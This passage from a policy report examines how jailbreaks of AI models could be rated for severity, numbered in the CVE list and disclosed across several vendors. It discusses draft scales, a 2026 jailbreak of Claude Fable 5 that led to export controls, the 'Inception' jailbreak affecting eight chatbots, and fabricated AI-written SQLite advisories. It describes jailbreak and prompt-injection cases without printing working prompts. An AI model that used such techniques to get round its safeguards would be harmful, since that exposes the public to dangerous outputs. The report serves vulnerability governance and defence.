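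| The prompt slightly corrupts the model's behaviour, rarely works and requires an account | Low integrity loss, high complexity, low privileges | 3.1 |
| The prompt slightly corrupts the model's behaviour and works for anyone | Low integrity loss | 5.3 |
| The recipe is a secret that the model should have kept | High confidentiality loss | 7.5 |
| The recipe is a secret, the attacker controls the model's behaviour, and the harm spreads beyond the model | High confidentiality and integrity loss, changed scope | 10.0 |

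The first reading is the most literal, and it gives the lowest possible score to a jailbreak that could help someone kill. Raters can reach a higher, more sensible score by stretching the metrics. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, lets raters note that a flaw could injure people, but doing so does not change the base score.

CVSS also doesn't account for how often an attack succeeds. Attack complexity is either low or high, and rating it high instead of low reduces the score in the table from 5.3 to 3.7, whether the prompt works half the time or once in a hundred tries.

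The effort also depends on whether the attacker has to find the jailbreak or only use it. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. Anyone who had a finished prompt could paste it in within a minute. Under CVSS, raters should assume that the attacker already knows the system's weaknesses well, which would make most jailbreaks look easy.

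One alternative is to measure effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to break a model's safeguards reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It put the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. These estimates are for whole models, but a registry could ask for the same kind of estimate with each jailbreak.

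### The jailbreak that took two models offline

The lack of an agreed scale became a political problem in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered people outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

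Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so its exact reasoning is unknown. But both Anthropic and the government connected the order to a jailbreak. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic did so on the day of the order and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In his letter lifting the restrictions on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as a response to concerns about jailbreaking, Asokan (2026) reports in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

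Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tested, at least eight, could write the same demonstration.

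Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was. According to CNAS, Anthropic called it potentially "narrow" and "non-universal", while the administration stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A security company's chief executive who had seen the research told Fortune that it was not aimed at offensive use.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but other people can repeat its comparison with weaker models. The comparison is good evidence that these results gave attackers little that was new. It covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have obtained from Fable.

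Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July, after training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The fix therefore made Fable less useful for ordinary coding, even if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor.

### Severity scales for jailbreaks

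Anthropic outlined a severity scale when it announced Fable's return, and soon afterwards published a fuller draft, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four factors:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
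- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The rater adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater cannot lower the calculated level but can raise it, for instance because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

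Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical bug disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging library. Before that disclosure, a jailbreak that made a model find the bug would have been serious. Today the same result would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the bug. By this logic, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably be CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's tests are right.

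The scale handles several things that CVSS cannot. It separates the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of using it, and in Anthropic's first outline a technique that needed many retries scored lower for ease. But it covers only cyberattacks, so scoring the poison recipe would need another version of the scale. It also excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its hidden instructions, which Anthropic publishes anyway. VulnCheck gave a CVE ID to a flaw of that kind in OpsTree REMS, so a report could qualify for the CVE list but fall outside Anthropic's scale.

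CNAS had published a rival proposal, also with four factors, on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. "Universality" and "diffusion" resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" measures how dangerous the output is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. "Depth", which has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft, records whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an agent carrying out an extended task. CNAS does not give a formula or levels. It wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce the attack, test it on models from across the industry and then rate it.

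Neither list of factors includes the number of developers affected, but 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does. 0DIN, which pays for jailbreaks of AI models, scores them from 0 to 10 on how many models and suppliers they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the outputs are. A registry concerned with transfer needs the first factor to know how many companies to warn.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and Google, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of Anthropic's factors, so the industry may be settling on one approach. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will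 have trouble winning trust, and favors having an outside body run it.

Researchers and vendors can disagree about whether a jailbreak worked before anyone scores its severity. Days after Fable's launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*.

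### Adding the deployment to the score

A jailbreak's consequences also depend on where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can control a company's live systems. The same prompt might embarrass a company that uses the chatbot and shut down one that uses the agent, yet Anthropic's draft gives it the same severity level in both cases.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to rate such risks. Like CVSS, it calculates a score from severity and exploitability factors, and it has an online calculator. It covers manipulated models, poisoned training data and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, but focuses first on agents. Resilient Cyber's author, a founding member of the project, considers it the most natural place for a shared jailbreak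 scale. The other founding members include people from NIST, CISA, Google and Anthropic, which might make agreement easier, but AIVSS was still a draft, at version 0.8, in mid-2026.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CERT/CC developed, produces a decision instead of a number. The user answers a few questions in a decision tree, which in CISA's version ends in one of four instructions, from keeping track of the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible. Some of the questions concern the organisation's own circumstances, so two organisations can correctly reach different decisions about the same flaw.

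CISA's directive on federal patching deadlines replaced CVSS with SSVC, according to Resilient Cyber. Resilient Cyber also cites research which found that using CVSS scores alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random.

For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no known exploitation, an attack that criminals could automate, and "total" technical impact. The person responsible for Copilot at a company would then consider how much the company depends on it and who could get hurt. CISA's version includes public well-being, so it can account for the victims of a poison recipe, which a CVSS base score cannot. A school whose homework chatbot was jailbroken by the chemist prompt might act at once, while a hospital that used the same model only to summarise letters might just track the flaw.

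Using SSVC requires knowing whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. For a jailbreak, the evidence is mostly in private conversations that only the model's provider can read. Automated estimates don't solve this problem. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. In November 2026, it still gave EchoLeak a 7% chance, higher than for 94% of CVEs, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers 18 months earlier.

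### How much work a scale would save

Dziemian and colleagues studied a contest that produced 8,648 successful attacks. If more than 90% of them fell below high severity, as with reports to the curl project, a registry could postpone all but about 860. But someone would have to rate every attack first, which at 15 minutes each would take about 2,160 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Rating the 27 strategies instead would take less than seven hours, so a severity scale saves far more time if the registry groups similar inputs first.

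Fifteen minutes may be an underestimate. Anthropic's scale lets a rater stop early based on capability gain, but checking this takes a lot of work because the rater has to find out what other models and tools can do. Anthropic ran Amazon's exploit demonstration on at least eight models. A registry could reduce this work by keeping a standard set of weaker models and automatically running every report on them, though an expert would still have to judge unfamiliar results.

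If two raters often disagree, the registry also has to pay for a third opinion or an appeal. Anthropic and CNAS report no test in which independent raters scored the same jailbreaks. It would be cheap to give 50 jailbreaks to several raters who don't work for the developers and count how often they choose the same level. The 82.2% agreement between Microsoft and NIST is a useful comparison, but it is for metrics that raters have had years to learn.

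0DIN gets consistent scores with less work by checking outputs against fixed lists, so the same output should get the same score every time. Its test for anthrax, for example, checks for particular technical details, and a finder needs a score of at least 70% to submit the jailbreak for a bounty. But an output can score well by mentioning the right subjects even if its instructions are wrong, so experts would need to check the high scores.

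A registry would also have to revisit the reports it postpones. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted finder keeps it secret, but gets the full score as soon as someone posts it online.

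## The spread of CVE numbering authorities and the entry of AI companies

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must agree to number a flaw before it can get a severity score in the CVE list. The CVE Program lets each of several hundred CNAs number the flaws within its own scope, an arrangement known as federation. Each new CNA brings its own staff, so the program can take in more flaws without a matching rise in its federal budget. OpenAI and Anthropic are now both CNAs, so each decides first whether a flaw in its own products gets an ID.

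### How the CNAs divide the work

The number of CVE numbering authorities (CNAs) passed 400 in 2024 and 460 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). It was 502 at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and more than 530 in August, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). The storage-software company Scality announced on 10 November that it had become a CNA and could now number flaws in its own products, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Scality devient autorité de numérotation CVE sous l’égide de l’ENISA* (2026).

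Many CNAs are suppliers like Scality. Others are research groups, national response teams, bug bounty platforms and vulnerability databases. Every CNA works under a Root, which helps organisations join and oversees the quality of their records. CISA and MITRE are at the top level. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, became a Root in November 2025 and wants to join them there. About a fifth of CNAs are in Europe.

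Small software projects can get CVE IDs through a foundation instead of becoming CNAs themselves. In November, the OpenJS Foundation announced that Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers, now gets all its CVE IDs through the foundation. Node.js requests and publishes them with an automated interface that any project the foundation hosts can use.

The number of CNAs has grown more slowly than the CVE list. In 2025, about 460 CNAs published an average of roughly 105 records each. In 2026, about 530 CNAs had published an average of 206 each by 5 December. Output varies widely among CNAs, and GitHub alone published thousands of records, but existing CNAs have probably published most of the additional ones.

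### The funding scare of April 2025

CNAs pay their own staff but publish their records through central services that MITRE runs under one federal contract. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its funding was about to run out. CISA extended the contract within hours, for 11 months according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* (2025). Meanwhile, members of the CVE Board announced a non-profit organisation that could take over the programme, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025).

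A CISA official later blamed a contract review for a short delay in the renewal and said operations had continued without disruption. CISA opposes handing the programme to a private organisation, which it says would face conflicts of interest, though it has considered finding a wider range of funders. In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability coordination work, said funding "has never been an issue", but she gave no details of the current contract.

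Two members of Congress proposed writing the CVE programme into federal law and creating a 15-member board to set its policies, with permanent seats for CISA, NIST and the top-level CVE authorities. In July 2026, the House Rules Committee declined to put the proposal to a vote. Cerkovnik welcomed the idea of a law but warned against one that fixed the details of how the programme works. The programme might, for example, need to bring AI experts into its leadership.

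O'Flaherty (2026) writes in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that many experts had criticised the programme as a single point of failure. Adding CNAs does little to fix this. If the central contract lapsed, 530 organisations could still examine flaws, but they might have nowhere to publish the results under a common set of numbers.

### The supplier decides first

In a federated system, two CNAs could give the same flaw different IDs unless a rule determines which one assigns the ID. The CVE Program prevents this with the right of first refusal, which usually belongs to the supplier.

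Suppose a researcher has published the chemist prompt that gets a poison recipe out of a chat model, and the model's developer is a CNA. The rules then work as follows:

1. The researcher asks the developer for an ID, and the developer has 72 hours to respond.
2. If the developer refuses or stays silent, a Root must decide whether the prompt exposes a vulnerability. The same happens, without the wait, if the developer has announced in advance that it does not number flaws of this kind.
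3. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must tell a CNA of last resort, or another CNA with a suitable scope, to assign an ID. This has to happen within 72 hours of the Root's learning of the refusal.

A published flaw can get a CVE number within about six days even if its developer objects. For an unpublished flaw, a researcher must open a dispute, and the rules set no such deadline for that. If the developer admits the vulnerability but doesn't want to assign it a number, the researcher can go to a CNA of last resort.

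Anyone can dispute a CNA's decision. Under the rules, CNAs should try to settle the dispute with the people involved before the formal procedure begins. Disagreements about a CNA's scope can go up through the Roots to the CVE Board, which makes the final decision. The Board can also expel a CNA that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules.

No rule requires other CNAs to accept a supplier's judgement that its product has no vulnerability, so they can overrule it. A supplier also loses its right to decide first if it takes requests only on terms that would prevent publication. This would apply to a developer that accepted jailbreak reports only through a bounty with a non-disclosure agreement.

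As a side effect, the rules also let a finder whose private report was refused speed up the process by publishing the flaw, which coordinated disclosure is supposed to prevent until a fix is ready. For the chemist prompt, that would mean publishing a working jailbreak to get it a CVE number.

### What AI companies have agreed to number

Under a policy set out on 20 November 2025, OpenAI assigns CVE IDs to security flaws in its products that outsiders report and that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses", which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels.

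Even a clear security flaw may not get a CVE ID. OpenAI generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes, such as a program customers install, but not to flaws on its own servers. It also requires a flaw to be exploitable and important, and it does not assign IDs to flaws found in its routine internal security work.

Microsoft handles flaws on its servers differently from OpenAI. It gave the Copilot flaw EchoLeak a CVE ID even though customers had nothing to install. Under OpenAI's policy, a ChatGPT flaw that let someone steal data in the same way would normally not get one.

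| Flaw | Who decides first | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in a program that OpenAI's customers install | OpenAI | An ID, if the bug is exploitable and important |
| A prompt injection that steals data from a chatbot on OpenAI's servers | OpenAI | Generally no ID |
| A similar theft from Microsoft's Copilot | Microsoft | An ID, as with EchoLeak |
| An unpublished jailbreak of an OpenAI model | OpenAI | No ID unless the finder wins a dispute |
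| A published jailbreak of an OpenAI model | OpenAI, then a Root | OpenAI refuses in advance, and a Root has to decide |
| A jailbreak of a downloadable model whose developer is not a CNA | A CNA of last resort | Depends on how it reads the rules |

OpenAI's position on server flaws comes close to breaking the rule against basing CVE ID decisions on the type of technology alone. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and OpenAI can argue that customers don't need an ID when they have nothing to update. But the rules also recommend an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm or others need to assess their risk. A company whose confidential files might have leaked through a chatbot would want to know, even if the flaw has since been fixed.

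Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the company's scope includes vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Claude is a service, so this wording is broad enough to cover a flaw in how the model behaves. But Anthropic could decide that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability.

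Google's bounty programme does not pay people for getting a model to produce forbidden content, which suggests that Google may not give many jailbreaks CVE IDs. A company can refuse to pay for a report and still give it an ID, but a CNA that sees jailbreaks as a content policy matter is unlikely to assign IDs to many of them.

The flaws most likely to go without a CVE number are therefore those that distinguish AI models from other software. A jailbreak that works on eight models is also harder to number because each developer is allowed to number only flaws in its own products. If all eight refuse, the finder can publish the prompt and ask a Root to decide, or possibly several Roots if the developers belong to different groups.

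### AI companies as finders of other people's bugs

The CVE Program has shown more interest in AI companies as finders of ordinary software bugs. At a conference in April 2026, days after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme. Johannes Kaspar Clos, an ENISA official, told Infosecurity Magazine he would welcome them as CNAs.

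By early August, the CVE Program had announced a trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which would let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find with their own models in other people's software. The programme proposed the trial because it thinks these companies may find flaws faster than existing CNA procedures can handle them.

A participating company has to supply reproducible evidence, and a person has to validate each finding. The record must identify the product by its repository or download and give the weakness type. The company should also propose a fix where possible. It should not assign an ID if an attack would require a setup that the supplier does not support or that hardly matters in practice.

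Much of the plan is about avoiding duplicates. A company in the pilot must not assign IDs to flaws in the products of any supplier that is a CNA. If a product's security policy names another CNA, the company has to work with that one in most cases. Otherwise, it must tell the supplier that the supplier can choose a CNA. The company may assign the ID itself if no CNA has done so after 72 hours. It also has to check for overlapping findings and consult the Root when in doubt.

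The pilot has an initial term of six months. After a formal review at the end of that term, the programme may continue, change, expand or end the pilot. A term that began in the summer of 2026 would end in early 2027, so the review has not happened yet.

By 2 November, Anthropic's own bug-hunting with its models had turned up 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. At that rate, the rest would include nearly 30,000 more real flaws, compared with about 48,000 CVE Records from all sources in 2025. The true number may be lower if reviewers began with the most convincing cases. Anthropic says independent human review limits how fast it can proceed, so the right to assign CVE IDs would not remove its main bottleneck.

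All of this concerns flaws found by AI rather than flaws in AI models. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes the same separation, covering bugs that the company finds in other people's software but generally not the reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. The pilot's conditions would suit model flaws badly in any case, because a chat model on its developer's servers has no download to point to, and the ban on assigning IDs to flaws in another CNA's products would stop Anthropic from assigning one to a jailbreak it found in an OpenAI model.

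### How well the CNAs are coping

Data from the first half of 2026 suggest that the extra load was uneven across CNAs. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examined each of the 100 most prolific CNAs for changes in its publication rate. Only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months, while the rest had held steady or slowed. Total publication had already begun to grow faster in October 2022, before AI tools were finding many bugs.

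The analysis apparently dates from June, since it describes Anthropic's Mythos model as banned, so it misses most of the year's surge. It also measures what CNAs publish, not what they receive. A CNA with steady output may be getting no more reports than before, or it may have a growing backlog. Empirical Security itself stresses that numbering is a human process in which people argue over whether a report deserves a CVE ID and whether there is time to deal with it.

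Organisers polled the audience at the CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026. Of those who responded, 49% worked on receiving and checking reports and 44% on assigning or publishing CVE IDs, with some doing both. Respondents strongly agreed that AI had increased their workload, and many said they could not sustain the current pace. In written comments, participants described backlogs, late CVE IDs, conflicts between CNAs over scope, and burnout.

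Researchers tended to say automation helped, while volunteers who maintain open-source software saw little reduction in manual work. Some participants used AI to draft records, reproduce bugs and find contact details for suppliers. A smaller group had noticed no meaningful change.

The survey is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are, because people who had trouble with AI-generated reports were more likely to attend a forum on that subject. The organisers called the poll a beta test for a broader survey. Participants disagreed on whether reports were getting better or worse. Several said that obviously bad AI reports were disappearing, but that incorrect ones now looked professional and took longer to dismiss.

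CNAs of last resort have a particularly hard job. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects and shared components that no CNA is clearly responsible for. His colleagues may have to decide with incomplete information, while the suppliers who could help are overloaded. The rules let these CNAs skip some work, such as notifying suppliers outside the programme. These CNAs would probably also receive any jailbreaks that a Root accepted over a developer's objection.

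Some CNAs have been putting several flaws under one ID. The CVE Board discussed the practice on 2 September and decided to prepare a rule that would require one ID per vulnerability, which had only been recommended. It also planned penalties for CNAs that break the rules, ranging from a notice and retraining to removal. Separate IDs help customers tell which of several bugs they have fixed. A binding rule would make it more important to count jailbreaks correctly, but nobody knows how to count them.

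### Fifty-four invented flaws

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published dozens of security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a small database that programmers build into other software. Some soon appeared in the CVE list. The NVD rated several as critical, and CISA agreed, according to *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026). Berger, a researcher at the software company JFrog, concluded that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were fabricated, probably by a language model. The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

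Berger compared the SQLite claims with the program's source code, then ran each advisory's demonstration on an official copy. One advisory attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist until two years after the version it named. Another cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third described a fix in a file that had not changed between the two versions. None of the demonstrations caused a crash.

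The advisories got through because no step required anyone to reproduce the bug. MITRE does not verify who submits reports through its public form, and the organisations further along the chain mostly added data to what they received. Red Hat gave one of the invented flaws the maximum score of 10.0, then reduced it to 7.6 a day later.

According to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis. The correction came within days, but only after outsiders had checked the reports. A simple automatic test might have caught some of the fakes earlier. At the July forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist.

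An invented jailbreak would be harder to expose, because it has no line numbers to look up and a few failed attempts don't show that it never works. Ruling out a success rate of 3% or more with 95% confidence would take 99 failed attempts per report. For 55 reports, that is 5,445 attempts, or about 90 hours of reading at a minute per answer. If a CNA numbered jailbreaks with as little checking as the SQLite advisories received, anyone with a language model could fill the list with entries that nobody had time to disprove.

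### CISA's plan for better records

On 22 September 2026, CISA published a framework for what it calls the CVE programme's "Quality Era", which follows a "Growth Era" in which the main aim was to add CNAs and records. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the framework's four areas as governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. CISA suggests ways to measure each, such as the number and diversity of active CNAs, the reliability of the central systems, and how often CNAs have to correct records after publication, but it sets no targets or deadlines.

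Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that specialists supported the plan's aims but doubted the plan itself. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CISA could already calculate many of these measures but does not share the results. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on product identifiers, said that the plan does not address the growing share of new records that lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. NIST's analysts spend most of their time supplying these names.

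A lower correction rate would not necessarily mean better records. The invented SQLite flaws were corrected only because someone looked into them, so a CNA whose records nobody checks could have a low correction rate. The measures Mascellino lists also leave out the reports that CNAs refuse. If every AI developer joined the programme and declined every jailbreak report, participation would rise and record quality would stay the same, but the CVE list would still contain almost nothing about how models fail.

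### Whether more CNAs would help with model flaws

More CVE numbering authorities add capacity for ordinary bugs. Suppliers know their own code, and when they assign CVE IDs to flaws in it, MITRE has fewer requests to handle. The same could be true of AI models. A developer can see the hidden system prompt, the exact model version and the logs, so it can reproduce a jailbreak far more reliably than MITRE could.

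A developer that becomes a CVE numbering authority (CNA) gains the right to decide first whether a flaw in its model gets a CVE ID, and it may not want a public list of its model's failures. Before the developer joins, someone who finds a jailbreak can take it straight to a CNA of last resort. Afterwards, the finder has to ask the developer first and, if the developer refuses and the jailbreak is unpublished, win a dispute. A new CNA may therefore add a hurdle instead of capacity for model flaws unless its policy is to number them, and OpenAI's policy is not to.

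Developers have good reason to be cautious. The CVE rules give little guidance on how to count jailbreaks, and a developer that conscientiously assigned CVE IDs to them would look less safe than competitors that refused.

A Root could do more to change this than another fifty CNAs. OpenAI's policy in effect refuses IDs for jailbreaks in advance, so if someone publishes a jailbreak of an OpenAI model and asks for an ID, the rules require a Root to decide for itself. A decision in the finder's favour would set a non-binding precedent for other CNAs. The Root could then pass the jailbreak to any CNA with a suitable scope, possibly a specialist body with the staff and computing power to run a prompt hundreds of times on many models. Setting up such a body would make little sense until a Root had accepted at least one jailbreak as a vulnerability.

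## CERT coordination when one flaw affects many AI developers

Assigning a CVE ID to the chemist prompt would not by itself tell eight developers that their models answer it. With ordinary software, a coordinator such as CERT/CC finds and notifies the affected suppliers, then tries to get them to fix the flaw and publish together. CERT/CC has also tried this with jailbreaks, most notably in 2025 with two that worked on most of the leading chatbots.

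### How multi-party disclosure works

Suppose the bug in the hospital's file-transfer server is in a free library that thirty other products contain. The finder has no list of those products and knows nobody at most of the companies, so a coordinator takes the case. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory does this work for CISA. Its analysts first check existing CVE Records and old cases to make sure the report is new. They then open a case and put the finder in touch with the supplier, preferably through VINCE, an online platform for such exchanges.

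With many suppliers, the rest of the work has five steps:

1. The coordinator works out which products contain the flaw, by asking the library's maintainers who uses their code and asking suppliers to check.
2. It notifies each supplier privately.
3. It proposes an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes anything about the flaw.
4. It keeps track of whether each supplier is affected and how far it has got with a fix.
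5. On the agreed day, the suppliers release their fixes and the coordinator publishes a note that lists them all.

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* warns that a coordinator will almost certainly miss a supplier or keep some waiting while others catch up. It also cites researchers who tried to warn many website operators about flaws in their sites and had the most trouble finding someone to contact.

CERT/CC calls the library case a vertical supply chain, because one fix passes down from the library's maintainers to everyone who uses their code. In a horizontal supply chain, several suppliers have built the same weakness into their own products, often by following the same flawed design, and each has to write its own fix. In 2002, researchers found such flaws in products using SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. CERT/CC still counts this among the most complex cases it has coordinated.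 Another case involved Android apps that handled encrypted connections badly. CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 of them and dealt with thousands of suppliers.

CERT/CC finds horizontal cases, in which one flaw affects products that different vendors developed separately, the hardest to coordinate, and it considers it fortunate that they are rare. They are common among model flaws, however, because many attacks transfer between models that different companies trained separately. A coordinator that accepted many jailbreaks would therefore spend much of its time on these cases.

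CERT/CC has tried to describe multi-party disclosure precisely enough for different organisations' software to work together. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) divides a case into three processes. The first tracks what each participant is doing with the report, such as checking it or deferring it. The second tracks the embargo. The third tracks whether the supplier knows of the flaw, has a fix and has delivered it, and whether the public and attackers know of the flaw.

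According to CERT/CC's *Message Types*, each participant has its own report process, but the whole case has a single embargo. One company can therefore reject a report while the others keep working on it, but if it publishes the details, the embargo ends for everyone. CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* describes this coordination model as a research project that is not yet ready for production use.

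### Two jailbreaks in eight chatbots

On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#667211 about two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on chatbots from competing companies. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the jailbreak named "Inception" affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The other affected all of these except Meta AI.

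| Company | When CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Dated 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | – | None |

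CERT/CC's usual policy is to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact a supplier, whether or not there is a fix. Five of the companies had slightly more than 45 days' notice, but X had less than three weeks. The note includes no reason for the staggered dates, but CERT/CC may have learned late that Grok was affected or had trouble finding the right person to contact. Microsoft has no separate entry in the note, perhaps because Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models at the time.

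DeepSeek took three weeks to answer. It accepted that the finder had a "traditional jailbreak attack" but denied that this was an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said the chatbot had made up the internal settings it appeared to reveal. The note's supplier list marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although the main text names it among the affected services. The entries seem to differ because CERT/CC was asking whether the jailbreak got past the chatbot's safeguards, which DeepSeek did not consider enough to make it a vulnerability.

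The supplier list gives the status of the six other companies as "unknown". CERT/CC also publishes a machine-readable version for security tools, but that format can mark a supplier only as affected or not affected, so the six companies are left out. The only supplier in the file is DeepSeek, marked as not affected. The file also has no CVE ID for either jailbreak, only CERT/CC's own number.

According to the note, various suppliers had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. It does not list which suppliers made changes or include model versions, success rates or retest results, so someone choosing between two of these chatbots in April 2025 could not have used it to tell which was still vulnerable. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the number of affected services increased the risk.

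CERT/CC's note put a flaw in eight companies' products under one number, which the CVE rules make difficult. Nobody had to decide whether the models shared code, because a CERT/CC note describes a case, which may contain several vulnerabilities.

CERT/CC seems less likely to manage this kind of coordination on a large scale. If it opened a case with eight suppliers for each of the 27 attack strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, it would have to obtain and track 216 responses. In the 2025 case, it published a statement from one of the seven companies it listed.

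### Earlier notes on model flaws

Coordination is much simpler when a flaw affects only one supplier, because nobody has to wait for a competitor. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), written by Christopher Cullen and published on 30 January 2025, describes a jailbreak of a single OpenAI model. The note includes a statement thanking the finder and promising continued work on making the models more robust against jailbreaks.

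CERT/CC was publishing notes on model flaws before chatbots became popular. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's malware detector, which used machine learning to recognise malicious files. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), the flaw got a CERT note but no CVE ID.

Cattell and colleagues use spam filters to explain when such a flaw is worth reporting. A report of one missed message helps neither the supplier nor its users. A simple procedure for getting messages past the filter is worth reporting, because the supplier may need to do more than add a few examples to its training data. By the same test, a prompt that works on many questions would be worth reporting, but a single lucky answer from a chatbot would not.

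A numbering authority applying today's CVE rules to the Cylance flaw would have to decide whether it was a specific flaw or an ordinary failure of an imperfect detector. CERT/CC could warn the public without deciding this. Its notes have so far been more flexible than CVE Records for model flaws, though few scanners or patching schedules depend on the notes.

### What CERT staff have learned from AI cases

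Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. The team focuses on AI systems used by defence and national security organisations. In an early Federal News Network interview, *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, CERT's director said that all the reported AI vulnerabilities were still under embargo.

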